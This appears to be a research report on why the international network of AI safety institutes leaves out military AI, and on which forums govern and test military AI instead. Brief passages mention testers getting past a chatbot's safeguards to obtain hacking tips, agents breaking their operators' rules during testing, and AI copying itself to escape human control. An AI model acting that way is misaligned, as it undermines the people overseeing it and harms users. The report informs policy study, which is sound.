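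Britain and the United States had taken a similar position at the UN in 2023. Other countries wanted a text saying that autonomous weapons should be reliable, explainable and traceable, qualities that evaluators try to measure. According to Boulanin, the countries that resisted most, including Britain and the United States, had already adopted such principles for their own forces. Both argued that the principles had no basis in international humanitarian law. Austria and Mexico replied that the talks were meant to develop that law further. The British and American governments were evidently willing to set themselves such standards, but not to negotiate them with other countries.

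Defence officials mostly stayed out of the civilian debate. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* describes a defence community that relied on its own standards and seemed to assume that exemptions would protect it from civilian rules. The think tank considered this a mistake because civilian rules also shape the commercial products that armies buy.

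The legal rationale for leaving out military AI probably constrains the EU AI Office, which implements the AI Act. The Act also applies in France, although the French institute does not enforce it. The other eight members are outside the EU, and the network makes no laws, so no one needs an exemption from them. The wish to keep defence decisions national could have influenced all ten members, but the written evidence for it comes from other negotiations.

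### What a military test would give away

Test results can help an army's enemies. If an institute found that an army's drone often failed to recognise vehicles in snow, an enemy who learned of it would know when to attack. The test method could also reveal which conditions the army expected to fight in.

No government is known to have given this as a reason for the network's civilian scope. The closest study, Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), concerns civilian models. It proposes that before giving information to the network, the British and American institutes ask whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security, and whether the information is a company's property. The answers sort information into three groups. The military examples in the last column extend the study's reasoning and do not appear in it.

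| Thurnherr's advice | Civilian examples | Possible military example |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | How many times to repeat a test |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, results after a model's release | The weather conditions in which an army tests a drone |
| Withhold from the network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights | The drone's failure rate in snow |

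Thurnherr also warns that safety research is hard to separate from capability research, because a safer system is often a more reliable one. This problem would be worse for weapons. A method that stopped a drone from attacking ambulances might also make it better at finding tanks, so a government that shared the method could be improving someone else's weapon.

Governments may not want even their allies to know about weaknesses in their military AI. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, commissioned by the British Foreign Office, examined five scenarios. It found that British defence would lose credibility with allies as well as adversaries if its AI merely seemed vulnerable. Yet it recommended sharing more with allies about threats, incidents and new methods of attack. A government therefore has an interest in hearing about other countries' failures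 while hiding its own.

Governments do share some work on military AI. In their response to the House of Lords, British ministers mentioned joint research on human control of military AI with NATO and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Both groups have long-established rules for handling secrets. Half of the network's ten members, the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, belong to neither. Governments were more cautious in the larger group at the 2026 REAIM summit, where signatories promised to share information about how they oversee military AI only "where consistent with national security".

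Secrecy is therefore a good explanation for why ten governments do not test a working weapon together, but it cannot explain why they have no shared guidance on evaluating military AI. Such guidance could consist of general methods, which Thurnherr would share by default and which make up almost all of the network's 2026 guide. When the institutes test whether models could help someone make biological weapons, they already publish general findings and keep the dangerous details to themselves.

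### Civilian ministries and willing companies

Most of the institutes belong to ministries for industry, science or technology. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the plan for the network in Seoul, according to CSIS. These facts are well documented, but their influence on the network's scope is an inference. A commerce department cannot order an air force to hand over its targeting software, and an official who proposed testing it would be interfering in another department's business.

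The institutes also get most of their access through agreements with AI companies. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) attributes the British institute's access to partnerships with the leading developers. By April 2026, its partners included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Few institutes can get access any other way. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues' *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, but not the United States or China. Of the twenty, only the EU had a binding duty of evaluation for developers of general-purpose models.

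In return, the institute tells companies about the weaknesses it finds so that they can repair them. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that in one test, British specialists needed about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips. This exchange would be harder to arrange for a military system. The company may have adapted the model to secret data and installed it on a defence ministry's computers, in which case it could not let a civilian tester in without the ministry's permission.

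Companies seem unlikely to withdraw their cooperation from an institute just because it works for the armed forces. Thurnherr warned that they might withhold information from an institute that shared it too widely, but that is a concern about sharing, not about military work. In February 2025, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) cited a series of announcements by major AI companies that were bringing their own models into national security work.

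The same AI Now statement contains evidence against the whole explanation. It was a response to the British institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute still belonged to the technology department at the time, so its civilian home had not prevented it from working with the military. In France, an earlier centre, listed in the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, was run by a computer science institute and a measurement laboratory. The body that now represents the country answers partly to the prime minister's security secretariat, but this move towards the security services did not bring military AI into the network.

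Governments may instead have put the institutes in civilian ministries because they already had civilian work in mind. In that case, the ministries later helped keep the scope narrow but were not the original reason for it.

### Dangerous models and malicious users

The Bletchley organisers concentrated on misuse, especially by non-state actors, and on loss of control. Boulanin mentions that some saw the summit as a response to growing interest in existential risk, the possibility that future AI could threaten humanity's survival. People who have that concern will look first at what a model can do and whether anyone can stop it.

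This view of AI's dangers does not include a state's lawful use of it. Suppose an army uses a program to suggest targets, the program works as designed, and officers approve its suggestions too quickly. Civilians may die even though no criminal has obtained the program and no one has lost control of it in the organisers' sense.

The network's tests rest on the same assumption. In the 2025 exercise on agents, an agent passed a malicious task only if it refused. That rule makes sense when a user asks for a fake passport, but an army that asks for a plan of attack wants the model to comply. The army needs to know whether the plan is accurate, lawful and likely to spare civilians, and testing for refusal would provide almost no information about this. To evaluate military AI, the members would need different tasks and different criteria for success.

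Critics noticed the gap early. In her Straits Times article *Military is the missing word in AI safety discussions*, former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake called it "remarkable" that none of the new safety institutes governed military AI. She cited a report by the Israeli magazine +972 on Lavender, a program that had allegedly identified tens of thousands of people in Gaza as targets. The Israeli military denied several parts of the report. Megivern, writing for the think tank Defense Priorities after the 2024 Seoul summit, called military AI "the elephant in the room" and also cited Lavender.

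Some critics suspected that the omission was convenient. Peter Burt of the campaign group Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly it was "telling" that the British summit had "explicitly ruled out" military uses. The organisers' scope paper contains no such statement, but the summit did leave them out. *Mind the Gap* (2024) makes a more technical criticism. It argues that while campaigners sought strict measures against future catastrophes, the debate about military AI neglected defence engineers' traditional method of specifying precisely what a system should do and then testing whether it does it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns of a race to the bottom in how governments judge the risks of using AI models for national security.

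The charge that the framing suited governments is partly convincing. Three months after Bletchley, the British government told the House of Lords that it wanted to remain free to develop military AI. A safety agenda in which states appear only as protectors would not have restricted that freedom. This shows that the government had a motive for leaving out military AI, but not that it did so for that reason. The organisers could have chosen the same two risks simply because they were worried about bioweapons and runaway AI. Many civil society groups also complained that corporate interests had captured the summit, as CSIS reported, but their main grievance was its neglect of bias, discrimination and jobs.

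Defenders of the narrow agenda reply that it made agreement possible. Almost all the countries at Bletchley had joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, and CSIS expected countries to agree fairly easily on keeping AI from helping to make such weapons. China and the United States both accepted the Bletchley Declaration, but both refused to sign the military declaration of February 2026. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the time that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead.

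The comparison makes agreement on military AI look harder than it was in 2023. The Bletchley Declaration contained few commitments. The first two REAIM summits produced similarly modest texts, and around 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed each one. The 2026 declaration was more specific, and by then relations between the United States and Europe had worsened. In 2023 or 2024, governments could probably have agreed on a vague sentence about military AI, but agreeing to test military systems together would have been much harder.

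There was also a practical case for starting small. Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised it to choose urgent topics that suited the institutes' skills and gained from collaboration. The Centre for Future Generations found Bletchley's focus on frontier AI understandable because such models behave in unexpected ways, but said governments should not neglect older kinds of AI. Both arguments support beginning with commercial models, but they don't require the members to permanently exclude military use of those models.

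### Which reasons have the best evidence?

The table ranks the reasons by how well the evidence supports them as explanations for the network, with the strongest first.

| Reason | Kind of evidence | Explains the summit? | Explains the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agenda concerned dangerous models and malicious users | The organisers wrote it down, and the members' tests reflect it | Yes | Yes |
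| 2. The institutes are mostly civilian and depend on companies | The facts are documented, their effect is inferred | Hardly | Partly |
| 3. Other forums dealt with military AI | SIPRI reports it as an interpretation, and South Korea kept the subjects apart | Yes, probably | Partly |
| 4. Defence is a national power under separate law | Documented for the EU's AI Act, inferred for the network | Possibly | Mainly for the EU AI Office |
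| 5. Military tests reveal secrets | Inferred from a study of civilian tests and from governments' habits | Hardly, because it ran no tests | Only the lack of joint tests on military systems |
| 6. China was taking part | An MP predicted it, and CSIS offers some support | Yes, probably | Only through the inherited agenda |

The second and third reasons are close in rank. The institutes' civilian character ranks second because it still affects what they can test, whereas other forums would not stop them from developing methods those forums lack. For the Bletchley summit alone, the reason involving China would rank second or third.

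The top-ranked reason explains how the members could leave out military AI without ever deciding to, though it does not rule out a deliberate choice. The ranking would change if a meeting record showed that a government had asked the others to avoid the subject, but no such record is public.

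## Do the member institutes already work with defence and security agencies?

The American, British and French institutes have formal ties to defence or security bodies. As far as is known, they use them mainly for national security testing of commercial models. No member is known to have tested a system that armed forces use to choose targets. The United States has gone furthest towards military work. One of its defence agencies now decides which commercial models count as dangerously good at hacking, and the American institute's parent agency is trying to make language models reliable enough for intelligence work.

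### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024 the American institute became chair of the network and of the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, in which American agencies test AI models together. NIST announced both in the same fact sheet.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's founding members. Two came from the Department of Defense: its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI in the armed forces, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The others were the Department of Energy with ten national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security with its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking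 part. The Department of Defense renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office that November but said the mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

The members planned to develop evaluations, assess risks together and carry out red-teaming, in which testers probe a model as an adversary would. The topics include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities".

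That last phrase could mean that the taskforce tests whether a commercial model would help a hostile country design a better missile, or that it tests how well a model would help American forces plan an attack. The first reading is more likely, because NIST gave the taskforce the aim of preventing adversaries from misusing American technology. A researcher at one of the ten laboratories, quoted by PNNL (2024), also described the work as finding out what risks a model might present to the public and whether people could use it for harm. But the second reading is still possible, because the defence department's AI office is a member and is mainly interested in using AI.

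The taskforce is not known to have published any evaluations under its own name, so its work is visible only through that of the American centre. By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, which let the testers see what a model could do when it did not refuse. Specialists from other agencies could take part and gave regular feedback through TRAINS. The centre's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified environments. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations involved the defence department or whether any concerned conventional warfare.

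### The NSA takes the lead on hacking tests

A month later President Trump gave the NSA the leading role in part of this work. His executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the treasury, defence and homeland security departments to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary scheme, developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

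NIST has a minor part in the scheme. The three departments must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, when they design it, but the head of the NSA does not have to consult NIST about which models to designate. In TRAINS, by contrast, the American centre chairs the group and the NSA is one member. Some officials thought the president had assigned a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By late August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

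The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The article proposes that the defence department bring in government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess.

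The NSA's job here is still national security testing, which does not include testing the army's own AI. The change matters to the network because the American centre can hardly share a classified benchmark with all nine other members.

Defence and intelligence officials have also gained influence over wider AI policy. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which also includes Emil Michael, the defence department's chief technology officer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy. He thought this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

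The centre still works with the NSA. In October 2026 they and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says that developers should, for example, confirm that an agent is contained before letting it resume work. The practices are the clearest published result of the centre's cooperation with a defence agency, and they cover how companies run their own experiments.

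No public agreement commits the centre to evaluating AI for the defence department. The centre does have an agreement with the General Services Administration, a civilian agency that buys goods and services for the rest of the government. Under this agreement, described in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, the centre supports evaluations for USAi, a platform that federal agencies use to adopt AI. The centre therefore already helps its own government decide which AI to use, as well as looking for ways that others could misuse it, and could in principle help an army make the same decision.

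### Language models for intelligence analysis

NIST also plans to work with the US intelligence community. In May 2026 it reorganised a research consortium that it had founded alongside the American institute and that had brought together more than 280 organisations. NIST announced that one of the six new task groups would work with IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency. The group, called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), will look for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that analysts can use large language models with confidence.

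Suppose an analyst gives a model a hundred reports and asks which describe the same arms shipment. The model might connect two unrelated shipments, or reveal a secret source to a colleague not cleared to know it. Both are faults in a tool that a security agency has chosen to use, and they can occur without a terrorist or a hostile state being involved, so BENGAL's work is not what the institutes usually mean by national security testing.

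It is not necessarily military AI either, because many intelligence analysts work for civilian agencies. But armies rely on the same kind of analysis, and a method that detects false connections between shipments would also detect them between tank columns. BENGAL is the best evidence that a civilian standards agency can test AI for a security agency's own use. It is weaker evidence about the network's members, since the consortium belongs to NIST as a whole and NIST did not name the American centre as the group's leader.

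### Britain's defence laboratory

In February 2025, the British government renamed its institute and announced the institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's scientific arm. Dstl researchers at Porton Down study chemical and biological weapons to defend against them, so they know which steps in making such weapons are hard.

The partnership seems to rely on this knowledge. On 24 February, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the two bodies were working together "to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI". He did not mention testing AI for British forces.

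The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* names six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute uses "autonomous systems" to mean AI that escapes human control, for example by copying itself across the internet, rather than armed drones.

The partners have no known joint publications, but this is weak evidence of how much they have done, because the institute's agenda explicitly withholds details of its work on dual-use science, the field Kyle said they shared. The government has given only general descriptions since then. Its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that "defence science agencies" work closely with the institute to monitor developments, address cyber threats and build resilience. The institute's review of 2025 describes exercises meant to stop new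 AI capabilities from catching the country off guard.

When British ministers wanted an AI institute to do more for defence, they chose the Alan Turing Institute rather than the AI Security Institute. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the government had proposed moving the Turing, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, towards national security and defence (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*). Clark described the AI Security Institute's job as understanding the risks of advanced AI and developing ways to reduce them.

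The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, saw the Dstl partnership as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), warned that such models have security weaknesses and that an adversary could extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the British institute would investigate these dangers, but cautioned that superficial tests might make the models look ready for military use when they were not. Khlaaf called for independent evaluation insulated from industry partnerships.

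No official reply to this criticism is known. Kyle's letter describes a narrower partnership than the one Khlaaf feared, though it does not mention AI Now. Dstl can help the institute judge whether a model gives out dangerous information about nerve agents without anyone approving that model for military use. The institute also refuses to certify any model as safe. Khlaaf's demand for independence is harder to answer, because the institute would presumably still need companies to give it access to their models if it ever evaluated them for the Ministry of Defence.

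### The French security secretariat

In France, a security body helps run the institute. The government created INESIA in January 2025 without making it a separate legal entity. It is steered by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. They coordinate four organisations that do the technical work: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN.

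The secretariat is less closely linked to the army than its name suggests. The SGDSN prepares the meetings at which the president and ministers decide on defence and security, oversees the protection of state secrets and coordinates work between ministries. The armed forces ministry, not the SGDSN, commands troops and buys their weapons, and it has had its own AI agency since 2024.

The government gave INESIA three tasks: to analyse systemic risks to national security, to help put AI regulation into practice, and to evaluate models' performance and reliability. The third is broad enough to include a military program, but INESIA's known work for the network has been civilian, such as grading French answers in the tests on fraud and leaks. INESIA's position gives the security services a say in its priorities and early knowledge of its results, but does not show that it tests the AI French soldiers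 use.

### The other members

Japan set up its institute in 2024 with the cooperation of ministries and agencies including the defence ministry and the national security secretariat. This gave defence officials a channel to the institute, but the institute belongs to an agency under the economy ministry.

The institutes of South Korea and Singapore are part of civilian research organisations, and in the network's joint tests they have worked on language, fraud, leaks and hacking. Australia's main known security link is its agreement with the British institute. In the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, the British AI minister singled out cyber security as an area where the risks were growing quickly.

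The EU AI Office can deal with national security risks even though the AI Act excludes military systems. Through the Act's code of practice, it asks developers of the most advanced models to assess whether these could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The office does not need a defence ministry's permission to ask for this, because the models are products on the European market.

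### Three cases

The following cases run from the institutes' usual work to the core of military AI.

| Case | What a tester would need to find out | Do the institutes test it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps a terrorist make a pathogen | How much further a novice gets with the model than with an internet search | Yes |
| A model helps an army defend its networks | Whether it stops intruders without disrupting the army's own operations | Partly: they test commercial models' hacking skills |
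| A model ranks targets for an army | Whether the ranking is accurate and lawful, and how far officers rely on it | No known test |

The first case is central to the British and American institutes' work. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests in areas critical to national security and public safety. It found that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus from scratch (viral recovery) with AI than with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A protocol is only a plan, and a terrorist would still have to obtain the materials and do the work, but a security service would want to know how much AI helps with the planning.

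The American centre has a similar project in chemistry. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions that it had developed with the centre. The questions are realistic and could come from either an honest chemist or a poisoner. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly on average. The best model got about 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Contrary to the testers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

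In the second case the institutes test some of the relevant skills. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the British institute's simulated 32-step attack much faster than a skilled person, who would usually need 20 hours. This result would matter to an army because such a model could help attackers break into its network or help its own staff find the weak points first. The British institute also studies how to protect systems against AI attacks and how to give defenders access to powerful tools before attackers get them.

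None of this shows how the model would behave on an army's network. It might mistake a routine software update for an attack and disconnect a radar station. The simulated company had no radars, so testing there could not reveal that failure. The American centre's agreements with developers would allow it to test a model in a classified environment, but no such test of a military defence tool is public. Trump's June order made the defence department responsible for protecting its own systems and did not give the centre the job of checking the AI tools the department uses.

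The boundary therefore depends more on what a tester is trying to find out than on whether the tester is civilian or military. The institutes ask what a commercial model would enable an attacker to do, which a defence laboratory can help answer. They rarely ask how well a model serves a security agency that has adopted it, although a civilian institute's results on that question can be useful to an army. The known exception is BENGAL, which belongs to NIST's consortium.

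In the third case, only that second question matters. Suppose a program ranks twenty buildings by military importance and puts a school near the top because enemy soldiers used it a month earlier. A tester would need to know how current the program's information was, what the soldiers had done since, and whether the officers checked before approving a strike. The armed forces hold the necessary data. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the American defence department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were looking for their own testing system, with benchmarks for particular missions. Among the subjects that a network member is known to have taken on, only the "conventional military capabilities" on the TRAINS list could include such a program.

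## Who governs and tests military AI instead?

Governments discuss military AI mainly through an expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the UN General Assembly, the REAIM summits and a declaration led by the United States. None of these has produced binding rules or is known to have tested an AI model. Armed forces test their own systems and publish little about the results.

| Forum | Subject | Who takes part | Binding? | Results by December 2026 |
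|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Lethal autonomous weapon systems | 128 parties, deciding by consensus | Undecided | Agreed elements of a future instrument, and two years to write it |
| UN General Assembly | Autonomous weapons and other military AI | All UN members, deciding by vote | No | Yearly resolutions, reports by the secretary-general, short meetings |
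| REAIM summits | Military AI in general | Invited governments, companies, researchers | No | Three summits, each with a declaration |
| Political Declaration | Military AI and autonomy | Governments that endorse it | No | A list of good practices; the US has suspended its work |

### The weapons convention

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Governments adopted it in 1980, and its protocols cover specific weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Since 2017, a group of governmental experts has considered whether autonomous weapon systems need new rules. The group's mandate does not cover other military AI, such as a program that suggests targets to an officer.

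The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others stopped any move towards binding rules at the Sixth Review Conference in 2021.

The experts do agree on some principles. International humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for using them. Many governments also favour a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict the rest. But they have spent years on the wording, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe:

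- China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most governments wanted to delete it, because a weapon that only injured people or destroyed property might otherwise escape the rules.
- India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets themselves. Without the word "identify", they argued, the rules might apply to ordinary guided missiles. Britain and most others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it.
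- Most governments accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) think existing law implicitly requires such control. The United States regards it as useful guidance for obeying the law.

The dispute over human control has the largest consequences. If Austria is right, the law already requires armies to keep human control over the weapons they use, and a new treaty would only spell this out. Governments would have to create that requirement if the United States is right.

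The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The report set out elements of a possible instrument but left open whether the instrument would be binding. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had said that the August draft captured much of the substance of the group's discussions.

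The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report. KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported beforehand that the United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and diplomats argued over a few words through the last night.

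They finally gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president said the instrument might combine binding and non-binding parts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding instrument.

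The new mandate is a small advance because the experts now have to draft an instrument rather than just formulate its elements. But the consensus rule still applies, so the governments that refused binding rules in 2026 can refuse them again in 2028.

Governments can get around the rule. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by a coalition of campaign groups, points to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a negotiating conference. That would take 65 countries, fewer than the number that wanted binding rules in November. Governments could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did in the 1990s to make the Ottawa treaty against landmines. The major military powers might not join a treaty made either way. KCLU notes that the United States never ratified the landmine treaty, though over time it stopped deploying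 the mines and reduced its stockpile.

### Resolutions and meetings at the United Nations

The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single government can block a resolution. Its resolutions on military AI are not binding, but they show where governments stand.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
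| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command systems, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States and five others |

The United States reversed its position on autonomous weapons between 2024 and 2025. Bruun and colleagues attribute this partly to the change of administration. China abstained in the 2025 vote on autonomous weapons but voted for the broader resolution on military AI. Seven of the nine countries in the network sponsored that resolution, and the United States voted against it.

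In the nuclear resolution, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. France, Britain and the United States voted against it, although all three had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

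The resolutions have led mostly to reports and meetings. In June 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, published a report on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 member states sent in their views, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues suggest that governments have less developed positions on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, such as planning and intelligence software.

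From 15 to 17 June 2026, governments and experts met in Geneva for the first UN exchange devoted to military AI in general. They discussed systems that recommend targets or courses of action to commanders. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that proposals ranged from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but that participants reached no consensus beyond broad agreement that they should talk further. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend.

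Most governments at the meeting wanted a permanent UN process, probably a working group open to all countries. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* predicted that this would take time, partly because the sponsors wanted to see how the autonomous weapons talks turned out first. No decision to create such a group is known. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in October the United States told a General Assembly committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain". The same committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in which, according to the ICRC, 163 states called for negotiating an instrument.

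### REAIM and the Political Declaration

Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover all military AI and include companies and researchers as well as governments. The hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russian diplomats have called the process "destructive", according to Just Security.

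About 60 countries endorsed the text from each of the first two military AI summits, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Only 35 signed the more specific text from the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. China endorsed only the first text, and the United States endorsed the first two but not the third.

An independent commission set up after the first summit published a longer guidance document, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. Kenya, a member of the network, will host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

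The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit and published the final version that November. The final version dropped the first draft's promise of human control over nuclear weapons. By November 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

Of the four forums' texts, the declaration deals most directly with testing. Governments that endorse it say they will carry out legal reviews, define what each system is for, and test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life. They also promise to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But each government decides for itself what counts as rigorous, and nobody checks. The endorsing countries met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups, including one on assurance, which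 means showing that a system is safe and reliable enough to use. That group's work might have grown into a shared testing programme, but Just Security reports that the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Separately from the forums, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a country that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is bound by the protocol. The United States never ratified it, but its defence department has required similar reviews since the 1970s.

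For a drone that hunts enemy radars, the lawyers would ask whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets. To answer the last question, they need technical evidence, including a measurement of how often the drone attacks civilian radars. If it attacks one civilian weather radar for every ten military ones, an army might lawfully use it over the open sea but not near an airport. A software update can change that rate, so an old review may no longer apply.

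The ICRC's concern about surrender is harder to test. Soldiers are not allowed to attack an enemy who is surrendering or is too badly wounded to fight. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told KCLU that autonomous weapons may misread signs of surrender or injury that a person would recognise. Testers could stage a surrender with a white flag, but not every way a frightened person might try to surrender.

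Article 36 has two weaknesses for military AI. It applies to weapons and to "means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree about whether a program that only recommends targets qualifies. The Asser Institute (2026), a Dutch centre for international law, reported growing recognition at the June exchange in Geneva that such programs need separate attention. The protocol also does not require a government to publish or share its reviews, so other countries cannot tell whether the drone passed because it was accurate or because the lawyers assumed it was.

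### How the United States tests

The American defence department regulates autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack.

A new autonomous weapon goes through several checks:

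1. Senior officials approve it before formal development begins. Some systems are exempt, such as those that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.
2. Engineers check the hardware and software, and testers try the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an adversary who tries to interfere with it.
3. Lawyers review the weapon.
4. Senior officials approve it again before troops receive it.
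5. If the system later changes, for instance because it has learned from new data, testers evaluate it again.

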